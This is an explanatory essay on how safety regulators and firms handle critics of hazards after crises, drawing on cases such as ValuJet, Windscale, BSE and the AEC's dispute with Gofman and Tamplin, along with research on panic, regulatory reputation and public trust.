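# How safety regulators and firms manage public dissent about hazards after a crisis

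## What does managing dissent about a hazard mean?

Managing dissent about a hazard means dealing with the critic, or with the audience that might believe the critic, instead of with the hazard the critic describes. After an accident or near miss involving a reactor, an aircraft or a chemical plant, company engineers, nearby residents or others usually say that the danger is larger than officials admit. The company and its regulator must then decide what to do about these critics, even if that means ignoring them. Nuclear power, aviation and chemicals have long records of managing dissent because accidents in those industries lead to inquiries, lawsuits and hearings that make internal files public.

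In May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 crashed into the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three days later David Hinson, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a Senate committee, "When we say an airline is safe to fly, it is safe to fly." He added that there was no grey area, Flight International reported. But in February FAA headquarters staff had written a report recommending that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its licence. Hinson testified at a House hearing in June that the report had not reached him at the time, according to the hearing record, the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Aviation Safety* (1996). By then the FAA had grounded the airline, which Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996) described as an embarrassment for the officials who had insisted that it was safe.

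ValuJet was the operator, the firm that runs the hazardous plant, aircraft or system. The FAA was the regulator, the public body that licenses and inspects operators and can order them to stop. The investigator, which in American aviation is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), finds and publishes the causes of accidents but does not license or promote the industry. The February report was inside dissent, which means warnings from employees, contractors or officials of the organisation concerned. Warnings also come from outside critics, such as scientists, residents, journalists, campaigners and rival experts.

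In practice, these roles can overlap. The FAA of 1996 had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. The overlap was worse in Britain in 1957. The UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the reactor that caught fire that October at Windscale, in north-west England, set up the committee of inquiry, and received its report. When a member of parliament asked for a completely independent committee in future, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan answered that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another, according to the record of parliamentary debates (Hansard, 1957).

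### The range of responses

The best response to a warning is to answer the claim and act on it if it proves correct. In February 1989 a cargo door tore off United Airlines Flight 811 after the plane left Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The parents of one victim argued that stray electric current had driven the door's latches open. The NTSB rejected that theory in 1990. It then recovered the door from the Pacific, and its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1992) replaced the earlier finding with an electrical one.

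Hearing without acting means giving critics a formal hearing that cannot change the decision. Anyone may petition the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, but none of the 38 petitions from fiscal years 2013 to 2016 led to an order, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017). This is an imperfect example, because the NRC has the power to issue such orders and all 38 petitions may have deserved to fail. But some petitioners complained that the staff who made the original decision also reviewed the challenge to it, and the auditors found the criteria so unclear that staff might reject petitions they should accept.

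Reassurance is a public statement that the hazard is under control, made to calm people and not to answer a specific claim. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the type was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2022), found that an internal review had by then identified the aircraft's flight-control software as an ongoing safety issue. (Boeing is a manufacturer and does not run airliners, but it faces an operator's choices when somebody warns about a design.)

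Withholding means keeping back information that bears on a critic's claim. Macmillan promised Parliament the "fullest possible information" about Windscale and published what he called a less technical version of the inquiry's report. The original became public only in January 1988, according to the journal reprint *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017).

Discrediting means attacking a critic's competence, motives or standing instead of the claim. Howard (2013) reported, from unsealed court documents, that the pesticide maker Syngenta had commissioned a psychological profile of a leading scientist critical of its weedkiller atrazine. The documents also showed a strategy aimed at Tyrone Hayes, a Berkeley biologist whose research suggested that atrazine feminises male frogs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes the same campaign in *Syngenta Harassed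 the Scientist Who Exposed Risks of its Herbicide Atrazine*. The campaign doesn't show whether Hayes was right about the frogs, because a company can also smear a critic who is mistaken.

Retaliation punishes a person for having warned, through dismissal, lost funding or exposure, for example. Senator William Cohen told the 1996 House hearing that, according to several FAA employees, the agency was trying to identify an inspector who had testified anonymously and to unscramble the disguised voice. Cohen presented this as an allegation and passed it to the Justice Department. More ordinary methods may work as well. In *Critics of pesticides*, Brian Martin (1996) listed transfers and blocked appointments, grants and publications among the things that happen to dissident experts.

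Martin, who studies the suppression of dissent, lists five tactics used by people who attack scientists (*Breaking the siege*, 2012). They cover up what they did, devalue the target, reinterpret events, use official processes to give an appearance of justice, and intimidate people. These tactics are close to withholding, discrediting, reassurance, hearing without acting and retaliation. But Martin's scheme is meant for attacks that are unjust to begin with; *When repression backfires* applies it to a massacre during the Indonesian occupation of East Timor. The scheme therefore doesn't cover officials who listen or critics who are wrong. Hazardous industries have both, and a fair account needs to include them.

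### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Ordinary crisis communication tells people what happened and what to do about it, and it would continue even if there were no critics. Macmillan was informing the public when he explained that the Windscale fire had started during a routine maintenance operation, but he was heading off a doubt when he added that the accident had "no bearing" on the safety of the power stations then under construction. He did attach a technical annex with reasons, which many officials don't do. Most statements both inform and head off doubts, so it makes more sense to judge a particular sentence than a whole speech.

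Honest disagreement is harder to separate from managing dissent, as Flight 811 shows. In April 1990 the cargo door was still 14,200 feet down, and the NTSB decided to report without it because it was unsure that anyone would ever recover it. Investigators had blamed earlier cargo-door failures on ground crews' mistakes, so damaged locks and a badly latched door seemed the natural explanation. The bereaved parents, Kevin and Susan Campbell, had spent $100,000 and gone through 5,000 pages of documents, according to The Seattle Times' *Eerie Questions Linger After Tragedy* (1990). They could also point to evidence that the ground worker had closed the door electrically without noticing anything odd, and that no warning light had come on in the cockpit.

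The recovered door showed that the latches had moved after somebody had properly closed and locked it, so the Campbells were right on the main point, though they seem to have been wrong about the timing. Kevin Campbell thought an electric current had moved the latches soon after take-off. The FAA's *Boeing 747-122* explains that the investigators concluded the latches had most likely moved before the engines started, because the door's motors had no power after that. So the board held a reasonable view on the evidence it had, and gave it up when better evidence arrived. Boeing's conduct looks worse, because its spokesman said in 1990 that the board had "very clearly ruled out electrical malfunction", although another Boeing spokesman had conceded the year before that a short circuit could, in theory, start the latch motors.

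Regulators and firms can manage dissent without lying, which requires knowing that a statement is false. At the ValuJet hearing, Cohen said that the senior officials had either misled the public unintentionally or believed false assurances from their own subordinates. In the Boeing case, the SEC found negligence, and the company and its former chief executive settled without admitting or denying the findings. A less technical version of an inquiry report may also be entirely accurate but omit a page that a critic needed.

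Motives are hard to establish, so it helps to have signs that do not depend on them. One sign is that the reply does not address the critic's claim. An outsider can check for this the same day by asking whether the official could have given the same answer if the critic had been right. An official could have said "There is no grey area" in either case, because the statement does not mention ValuJet's maintenance. The check will sometimes flag an official who was merely badly briefed.

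The other sign is an internal document that contradicts the public line, which usually takes years, or a lawsuit, to surface. Ramon Lopez, a Flight International reporter, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain an FAA letter of February 1996 that barred ValuJet from expanding without the agency's approval. Neither the FAA nor ValuJet had disclosed the restriction, and the airline had told the public that it was slowing down to smooth out some rough edges. The letter is strong evidence because the FAA sent it to ValuJet, so both knew of the restriction. A staff memo is weaker evidence, because large organisations produce memos on every side of a question and someone can always find one that turned out to be right. Hinson partly relied on this kind of argument in his defence of the February report, saying that it had called only for "consideration" of recertification and that the FAA's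 Atlanta office had separately begun a special inspection of the airline two days later.

### Judging what followed

When officials have clearly managed a critic instead of answering the criticism, there are three ways to judge whether safety suffered, and they can lead to different conclusions.

The narrowest measure is whether anyone fixed the specific hazard. In July 1988, after an earlier failure of the same kind of door, the FAA ordered American airlines to reinforce the aluminium locks on their older 747 cargo doors with steel. Some airlines had until mid-1990 to do it, and the aircraft that flew as Flight 811 had not yet been modified. In March 1989, five weeks after the accident, the agency cut the deadline to 30 days. By that measure the system worked, but late. Both orders came long before the NTSB accepted the electrical explanation, so the Campbells' theory can hardly have been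 the reason for them.

A wider measure is whether accidents or precursors became less frequent across the industry. A precursor is a recorded event, such as an emergency reactor shutdown, that is more common than an accident and can lead to one. One occurred in 1987, when the door of a Pan Am 747 came partly open on a flight out of London. Another occurred in June 1991, about two years after the FAA brought forward the deadline for steel locks, when a short circuit opened the door of a United 747 at a New York airport. Two events are too few to show a trend, but the second suggests that stronger locks had not fixed the wiring problem.

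The last measure is institutional change, meaning changes to the rules, the regulator's powers, or who investigates whom. According to the FAA's own case history, Flight 811 led to no specific regulatory change because the agency had already tightened its cargo-door rules after a DC-10 crashed near Paris in 1974, killing 346 people. The FAA attributed the problem to how people had applied those rules to the 747.

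Officials tend to cite the number of accidents as evidence of safety. Mary Schiavo, then inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, testified in 1996 that whenever her office found problems at the FAA, it was told that safety had not been compromised and that there had never been a major crash. The second answer is weak evidence of safety because major crashes are rare.

Take a fleet of 100 reactors that runs for 20 years without an accident. That makes 2,000 reactor-years, one reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Say the officials are right and the true rate is 1 accident per 2,000 reactor-years. On average such a fleet would have one accident in the period, but chance does not deal accidents out evenly, and the probability of seeing none is

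(1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ e^−1 ≈ 37%.

If the critics are right and the rate is twice as high, the average is two accidents and the probability of seeing none is about e^−2, or 14%, so a clean record is far from refuting them. Someone who initially gave the two sides even odds should, after those twenty years without an accident, put about 73% on the officials being right. A clean record would become less than 5% likely at the critics' rate only after around 3,000 reactor-years, which would take ten more years without an accident.

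A single accident does not settle the matter in the critics' favor either. The chance of exactly one accident in 2,000 reactor-years is 37% at the lower rate and 27% at the higher, so one accident provides almost no evidence about which rate is true, although it may provide a great deal about a fault in a particular part, such as a valve. These figures assume that the rate stays constant and that accidents are independent, which may not hold because reactors age and many share a design.

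Counts are more reliable when there are more events to count. Hinson told the House that American airlines had gone from a fatal accident every 860,000 or so departures in 1978 to one every 1.82 million, and with that much flying the improvement is probably real. But the industry's rate doesn't show how safe one young airline is. Counting precursors to accidents, such as emergency shutdowns, helps because they are more common. If shutdowns were a hundred times as common as accidents, the imaginary fleet would record about 100 of them at the lower rate and 200 at the higher, and chance would almost never hide a difference that large. This method assumes that shutdowns rise and fall with the real danger and that operators keep reporting them honestly.

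### Which cases get into the record

Well-documented cases are mostly those in which the management of dissent failed and somebody exposed it, a further difficulty that better arithmetic will not remove. Almost everything above comes from records that somebody forced into the open: court documents, a freedom-of-information request, an SEC order, and a congressional hearing after 110 deaths. Schiavo testified that her office got the ValuJet memos piece by piece, as individuals inside the FAA came forward.

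To see what that does, imagine that officials brush off 100 warnings, of which 10 are correct and end in accidents. Ten inquiries follow. Anyone who reads the inquiries will find ten warnings, all of them ignored and all of them right, and will never come across the other 90. Ignoring critics will look like a reliable route to disaster, when in this example it went wrong one time in ten. (One in ten may still be far too often, if the accident is a reactor fire.)

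The filter also hides cases in which no accident followed. If a firm silenced an engineer in 1975 and the pipe held, there was no inquiry and there is no file. There is also little record of cases in which a manager agreed with a worrying memo and quickly had the part replaced. The famous cases are therefore good evidence of how officials manage dissent and what they knew at the time, but poor evidence of how often this happens or how often it ends badly.

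Records that include every complaint, whatever its outcome, partly solve this problem. The NRC's list of petitions, for example, includes all 38, even any that were foolish. But the auditors checked whether staff had followed procedure, not how many of the petitioners had been right about the hazard.

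## Why do regulators and firms reassure, and does it keep the public's trust?

Officials who reassure the public often seem to believe that the danger is small. Their files rarely reveal enough to check this, but the British government's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, is an exception. BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle, first confirmed in Britain in December 1986. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips examined ten years of official conduct in this food safety case and published its findings in 16 volumes.

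During those years, the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* reports, the government told people that there was "no evidence that BSE can be transmitted to humans" and that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the probable cause. The agriculture minister Nick Brown told Parliament that the variant had killed 86 people by February 2001 (Hansard, 2001).

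The BSE Inquiry cleared the government of lying. Most of the people handling BSE thought the risk to humans was remote, but "they did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude", according to a passage quoted in The Independent. Officials did not hide the research that made BSE look less and less like scrapie, a sheep disease that does not infect people. But according to the inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), they did not tell the public about any change in how likely they thought it was that humans could catch BSE.

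Sincere belief explains why ministers were calm, but not why they left so little room for doubt, since someone who thinks a risk is remote can say so. Brown told Parliament that the official line did not recognise that any other view might be valid, and that dissident scientists tended to meet with derision. According to The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*, decision-makers heard only what they wanted to hear from their own experts. If so, they were partly responsible for their own sincere belief that the risk was remote.

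A duty to promote the industry is an obvious possible cause of the reassurance, because the same ministry looked after both farmers and food safety. The FAA's dual mandate raises the same suspicion. The Irish Times reported that the inquiry found no deliberate intention to protect farming at the consumer's expense. The arrangement could still have contributed, because a duty to farmers can affect which evidence an official finds convincing even if the official never chooses farmers over consumers. The government had already set up a separate Food Standards Agency, with consumer protection as its main objective, before the inquiry reported.

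Legal liability is the motive with the least evidence, and it probably encourages silence more than reassurance. Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) note in *Damage control* that regulators must sometimes stay silent for legal reasons. A firm that fears lawsuits also has good reason to admit nothing, and Boeing admitted nothing when it settled with the SEC. But the SEC's case rested on what Boeing had said about the 737 MAX's safety, so a cautious lawyer would probably have advised the company to say less. When a firm offers sweeping reassurance anyway, another motive has probably outweighed the legal one.

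### Fear of panic

Officials often say they kept quiet to prevent panic. The sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) writes in *Panic* that during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the utility's representatives didn't tell even government officials how serious it was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern".

Sociologists who study disasters have looked for panic for decades and found very little of it. One common definition of panic is flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) reviewed the main studies and concluded that such behaviour is very rare, brief and usually confined to a handful of people. He told Clarke that he would struggle to cite more than a very few marginal instances from nearly 700 field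 studies.

The study closest to nuclear power examined how people reacted to a fictitious Swedish radio news programme about a nuclear plant accident that had sent radioactive clouds over southern Sweden. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later described people fleeing. The media had invented almost all of this panic. When Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues surveyed the audience systematically, they found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

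People can also be too calm. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Around 1,200 had been in the room where the deaths occurred, and when staff told them to leave, most filed calmly towards the exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but Clarke argues that panic probably caused none of the deaths and that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner. A soothing announcement in a fire like that could kill people by delaying their escape.

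This evidence has gaps. Clarke concedes that nobody has done a full survey of disasters, so there are no statistics on how rare panic is, and much of the fieldwork concerns visible hazards such as floods, earthquakes and tornadoes. A more important gap is that officials often fear something other than what sociologists call panic. In the BSE case, the government wanted to prevent an alarmist over-reaction, which presumably meant shoppers giving up beef, and they could do that without panicking in the sociologists' sense. Quarantelli also does not cover financial panics, which he leaves to economists. A rush of withdrawals can bring down a sound bank even if every depositor is acting sensibly, so a banking regulator has a better reason to fear alarm than a reactor operator does.

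Fear of panic may also be an excuse. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) argues that it was no accident that myths about a fragile public gained ground again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although people at the World Trade Center had behaved well. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) draw on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks to propose that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They call the argument "evocative, not definitive", and it is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for showing how often it happens. But it is a good reason to be wary when an official says, after the event, that the aim was to prevent panic, because that sounds much better than saying the aim was to avoid embarrassment.

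### Reputation, and the choice between silence and reply

Political scientists who study agencies' reputations have the most systematic data on how regulators answer critics, though most of it comes from financial regulators. Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013), in *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, collected public opinions about Israel's banking regulator from 1998 to mid-2009 and recorded whether the regulator answered them. It tended to stay silent on matters where its reputation was strong or that fell outside its jurisdiction. It was more likely to reply about core tasks on which its reputation was still forming.

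A regulator's response also depends on what critics accuse it of. *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication* (2015), by the same three researchers, examined the regulator's replies from 1996 to 2012. The regulator tended to deny that it was too strict. It was more willing to admit a problem when critics called it too lenient, but it mostly blamed somebody else. Critics of safety regulators usually call them too lenient, yet David Hinson of the FAA conceded nothing three days after the ValuJet crash, which is one reason not to apply the banking results directly to aviation.

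The German study has the most published detail. In *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses*, Bach, Jugl and colleagues examined every article that mentioned BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a leading newspaper, from 2002 to 2016. Of the 4,312 articles, 710 contained a judgment of the agency, and about 65% of those were negative. BaFin replied in 101 of the 710, or 14%. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature of an article raised or lowered the odds of a reply, holding the other features constant.

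BaFin's odds of replying to an article were about six times as high if the article judged it negatively rather than positively. For example, if it had replied to 3% of favourable articles, it would have replied to about 16% of otherwise similar critical ones. Criticism of its results roughly doubled the odds, and so did criticism that it had not followed rules and procedures. Press coverage was mostly negative on both. Doubts about its expertise made no clear difference, and the press was more evenly split on that subject. Doubts about its ethics made no clear difference either, though only 15 articles dealt with ethics alone.

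Whether BaFin replied also depended on who was speaking. Criticism from governments, courts and regulated companies raised the odds of a reply, but criticism from experts, campaign groups and ordinary citizens, who make up most of the outside critics of a hazardous industry, had no measurable effect. Comments from BaFin's own current and former employees had the largest effect, raising the odds about thirteenfold, though this estimate is rough (the published standard error allows anything from about 5 to 38). The researchers reread the articles and found that BaFin tended to reply to its staff because it agreed with them.

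A weakness of the method is that when an article contained no reply, the researchers assumed that the journalist had asked for one and that BaFin had chosen not to answer. They couldn't see replies that appeared elsewhere, or the agency's private conversations with banks. They also hesitate to extend their findings beyond financial regulators, but they summarise the nearest evidence from a physical hazard, a comparison of how American and European regulators responded to claims that they had underestimated the health risks of the weedkiller glyphosate. A regulator with a strong reputation stayed almost silent, while those still building one defended themselves in public and stressed their technical skill. That fits the banking pattern, although it is a single controversy.

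These studies count replies, so they can't show what goes on inside an agency. For *Is a Good Reputation a Dangerous Thing?*, Clarke, Siegl and Holman (2025) studied a British regulator of a high-risk industry through 68 documents, 19 interviews, 9 focus groups and seven observations of its work, drawing on outsiders as well as staff. They found a culture built on professionalism, independence and following process, all of which supported a reputation central to how the organisation saw itself. They argue that the drive to protect this reputation has benefits but also a potential "dark side". A regulator that wants to be known as rigorous has reason to be rigorous, but also to dislike evidence that it wasn't. One case study can't show which effect is stronger.

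### Testing replies on citizens

Agencies may reply in order to protect themselves. Aleksovska and her colleagues tested whether such replies work in a study of 1,568 Danish adults between April and June 2022. Each person read two invented but realistic news stories about a regulator's failure. The stories involved broccoli with too much pesticide that had poisoned people, hackers who had taken patients' data from an unsecured hospital server, or a bank whose faulty IT system had overcharged its customers. Most stories presented the regulator as too lenient, but one version of the bank story presented it as too strict.

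The researchers then randomly varied the ending. In one version, the regulator declined to comment. In two others, it admitted the problem but either said it had kept to acceptable standards or blamed a lack of resources. In another two, it accepted responsibility and either gave an unconditional apology or said it had assigned more staff to prevent a repeat. In a control version, nobody asked the regulator for a comment. Readers then rated the regulator's ability, goodwill and integrity, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. The table below combines the two replies that admitted a problem into one group and the two that accepted responsibility into another.

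| Story | No comment sought | Declined to comment | Admitted the problem | Accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, too lenient | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection, too lenient | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance, too lenient | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Finance, too strict | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.59 |

Silence has the lowest score in every row, but many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Accepting responsibility scored clearly higher than silence in the three stories about lenient regulators, while only admitting the problem did so just in the finance story. When the regulator had been too strict, nothing it said made a clear difference. The largest gap between silence and a group of replies was 0.56 points, about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much readers' scores varied), so a good reply improves opinion only modestly.

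The researchers could not statistically distinguish the effect of accepting responsibility from that of admitting the problem in any of the three stories, though they had expected accepting responsibility to be the key to trust. The individual replies that did best were the claim to have met acceptable standards, which beat silence only in the food and finance stories, and the promise of more staff, which beat it only in the data and finance stories. The plain apology did not stand out in any story.

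In a series of similar experiments with US adults, Lee's *Managing bureaucratic reputation in the face of crises* (2022) also found that agencies lost less reputation when they explained a crisis than when they said nothing. People's earlier opinion of the agency and the type of crisis also mattered, though not in the way that theories of crisis communication had predicted. Lee studied service agencies and measured their reputation, whereas the Danish team studied regulators and measured trust, so the two sets of results support each other only loosely. Aleksovska and colleagues also cite a Dutch-led experiment from 2018 in which a regulator lost less trust if it disclosed a failure in a press release before the bad coverage began.

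None of this shows that reassurance is good for safety. The experiments measured opinion just after people had read one message, and the Danish study didn't measure trust beforehand, so it can't show whether a reply repaired any. Danes also trust their government more than most people do. More importantly, the stories never revealed whether the regulator's reply was true, so a regulator that falsely claimed to have met acceptable standards would have scored the same as an honest one. All the stories also began with harm that had already come to light, whereas a critic's warning usually concerns harm that may never happen.

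### When a reassurance fails

These experiments did not test reassurances that later prove false. The BSE Inquiry wrote that the public felt betrayed after the announcement of March 1996, and that confidence in government statements about risk was "a further casualty of BSE". This was the inquiry's judgment and not a measurement, but it suggests that people also lost confidence in what the government said about risks other than beef.

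Clarke describes something similar at the US Army, which was destroying its stockpile of chemical weapons. Its representatives said that none of the chemicals could escape. After mustard gas and sarin did escape, they said that there had been no danger to nearby communities, and researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. Clarke worries that people may not believe the Army in a real emergency. (Some of them may have distrusted it before the leaks, of course.)

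In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 college students to imagine living near a nuclear plant and to rate how far each of 45 news items would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The bad news had much larger effects than the good. He reasoned that people notice failures more than safe operation, which is mostly an absence of events, that they give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible, and that those who distrust a manager avoid the contact that might change their minds. The good news with the strongest effect was the creation of a local board with legal power to shut the plant down.

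Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon repeated the exercise in 2004 with nearly 400 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food, and again found that bad news had more effect than good news. But people with firm views mostly read the news in line with what they already believed, so supporters of the technology didn't show the same asymmetry as opponents. Bad news still had more effect on undecided people. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the asymmetry also depends on how specific the news is and how dangerous the hazard seems. All these studies asked people to predict or report their own reactions, which is weaker evidence than measuring changes in trust over several years.

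If Slovic is even roughly right, it may seem odd that officials reassure anyone. Some simple arithmetic shows why they might. Say that a reassurance which holds up earns one unit of trust and one which fails costs nine. If *p* is the chance that it fails, the average gain is

(1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p*,

which is positive whenever *p* is below 10%. An official who puts the chance at 1% will see reassurance as an easy choice. But if the true chance is 20%, each reassurance loses one unit of trust on average. The decision therefore depends on the official's own estimate of the danger, which is the very thing that the critic is disputing.

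The arithmetic also leaves out people who are harmed because they believe the statement. In the BSE case, the government introduced precautions to protect people but didn't tell those enforcing them that human lives might be at stake, and enforcement was poor. Brown said that ministers should have stressed the importance of the precautions instead of giving the impression that BSE posed no risk to humans. If ministers had called the risk remote and said that the precautions were there in case that was wrong, they would have had much less to retract in 1996.

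## How were nuclear critics treated in the United States, and did reactors become safer?

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating American nuclear power. It also funded research into whether radiation was harming people, so a scientist who thought the danger was greater than the AEC admitted might be funded by the AEC.

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin were in that position. They worked at Livermore, a laboratory that the University of California ran for the AEC, in a programme set up in 1963 to study the effects of fallout from nuclear tests. Gofman, a chemist and physician who had studied under the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, led the programme.

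### The AEC and its own scientists

Their dispute with the AEC grew out of a mistaken claim by Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh. In 1969 he claimed that fallout had killed about 400,000 American infants (some accounts give 375,000). Infant mortality had fallen quickly between 1935 and 1950 and more slowly afterwards. Sternglass assumed that the faster fall should have continued, and blamed fallout for the difference. The AEC replied that sulpha drugs and antibiotics had made the earlier period exceptional. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) recounts another objection, from two British scientists who usually disagreed with the AEC. They pointed out that extending Sternglass's trend backwards implied that every American baby born in some year less than a century earlier had died.

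Tamplin checked the claim for his colleagues at Livermore and concluded that Sternglass had overstated the effect at least a hundredfold. His own estimate was still as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology division, liked the rebuttal but objected to this estimate. He suggested that Tamplin publish the rebuttal in the magazine Environment and send his estimates to a technical journal with expert referees. Totter had scientific reasons, since he thought that Tamplin had overlooked experiments on mice and dogs and that the estimates were "simply incorrect". But his plan would also have given the public only the reassuring half of the paper. Tamplin refused. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published his article that December, and the AEC did not try to stop it.

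By then he and Gofman had moved on to nuclear power. In October 1969 they told a conference of engineers that if every American received the radiation dose that federal guidelines allowed for the population, about 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. The allowed dose was 0.17 rem a year, a rem being a unit of radiation dose. Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, sets out their arithmetic. Thirty years at 0.17 rem comes to about 5 rem. They assumed that each rem raises the cancer rate by 1%, so 5 rem raises it by 5%. Cancer struck about 280 in every 100,000 Americans a year, and 5% of 280 is 14. Among roughly 100 million Americans over 30, that makes

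14 × 1,000 = 14,000 extra cancers a year,

and an allowance for younger people accounts for most of the rest. They later decided that radiation was twice as potent as they had thought, and raised the estimate to 32,000.

The most disputed step was the figure of 1% per rem. Gofman and Tamplin had derived it from people exposed to far larger doses, assuming that the risk fell in proportion to the dose. AEC staff thought that a small dose spread over years probably did less harm than this assumption implied. The AEC also objected that nobody was receiving the permitted dose. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity they were allowed to release into water and less than 1% of their limit for air, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor. One AEC commissioner estimated that all the plants then running, under construction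 or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year.

Gofman and Tamplin had conceded that actual doses were far below the limit, but they worried about what the rules would allow as the industry grew. If plants could easily stay that far below the limit, that was also a reason to lower it.

The AEC's commissioners considered requiring laboratory scientists to clear public statements in advance, but Seaborg argued strongly against it and they agreed to leave the criticism to other scientists. Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, nevertheless pressed Tamplin to change a paper for a scientific meeting in December 1969. Gofman and Tamplin said that Batzel's changes left little except "the prepositions and conjunctions". Walker thinks they exaggerated, because the paper Tamplin delivered was as forceful as his earlier ones, but he calls the censorship indefensible. Calabrese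 writes that the laboratory backed down after Gofman, by his own account, told the meeting's organisers not to trust anything that came out of Livermore.

In July 1970 the Washington Post reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. Gofman had lost two of twelve, which he didn't consider a reprisal because other offices had suffered as much. Two officials from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) went to Livermore to investigate at the request of the agency's overseers in Congress. They found no evidence of retaliation, according to the minutes of an AEC advisory committee (1970). The AEC said that every laboratory's budget had shrunk, that Tamplin's work had a low priority, and that he could still use published literature to criticise radiation standards. Senator Edmund Muskie rejected the findings as biased and asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science to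 investigate instead.

Walker, who wrote as the NRC's historian with full access to its records, concluded that the cut was "retaliatory in intent and effect". The evidence is circumstantial, and he could not tell whether the commissioners had voted for the cut or officials had arranged it informally. But Tamplin lost far more than his colleagues, and his work became a low priority only after he began to attack the AEC. AEC staff had also written a paper on the advantages and drawbacks of "definitive action with respect to Gofman and Tamplin". This evidence is better than the AEC's investigation of itself. Both men eventually left Livermore.

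Their science was much weaker than their complaint about how the AEC had treated them. Calabrese reports that they wrote 14 papers in about three weeks to prepare for a congressional hearing. Charles Mays of the University of Utah, who had himself sharply criticised the AEC's statements on fallout, counted 71 numerical mistakes in ten pages of one paper and accused them of leaving out data that did not fit. A statistician at the National Cancer Institute thought their risk estimates were ten times too high even on their own assumptions.

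Calabrese thinks regulators were wrong to adopt the straight-line model. He reports that expert committees a decade later used that model, as Gofman and Tamplin had, but put the risk about ten times lower than the two men did.

In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets for new plants that would, in effect, cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. Gofman and Tamplin had originally asked for a tenfold cut. They were only partly responsible for the change, because the AEC's regulatory staff had started work on tighter limits before the dispute, and the AEC feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency would set them first. But the AEC's overseers in Congress had blocked numerical targets in 1970 and still opposed them in 1971, and Walker doubts that the AEC would have defied them without pressure from its critics. The practical gain was probably small, since the hazard was minor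 and most operating plants already met the new targets.

### The emergency cooling hearings

A core meltdown was a much larger hazard. If a big pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel would keep producing heat even after shutdown. The molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel around it and then through the containment building. An AEC task force accepted in 1967 that the building might not contain a meltdown, so public safety came to depend on an emergency system that would flood the core with water.

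In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core. Steam blocked the emergency water, about 90% of which ran out through the same break that had drained the model. The model was a poor copy of a power reactor, with a core nine inches long instead of twelve feet, so the AEC had reasonable grounds to think real systems would do better.

The AEC had much less excuse for withholding the test result, even from its overseers in Congress. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC was then under pressure to license plants faster, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor. The AEC issued interim requirements for emergency cooling in June 1971, hoping to settle the matter quietly, but news of the tests got out. The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the requirements, scientists at the AEC's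 own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts, and the AEC decided to hold public hearings.

The hearings lasted 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973, and the transcript filled more than 22,000 pages. Sixty citizens' groups took part, and the Union of Concerned Scientists provided their technical support. Ford and Kendall (1974), writing for the union in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, call the hearings a watershed because the AEC had never before let the public examine how it made its safety policy.

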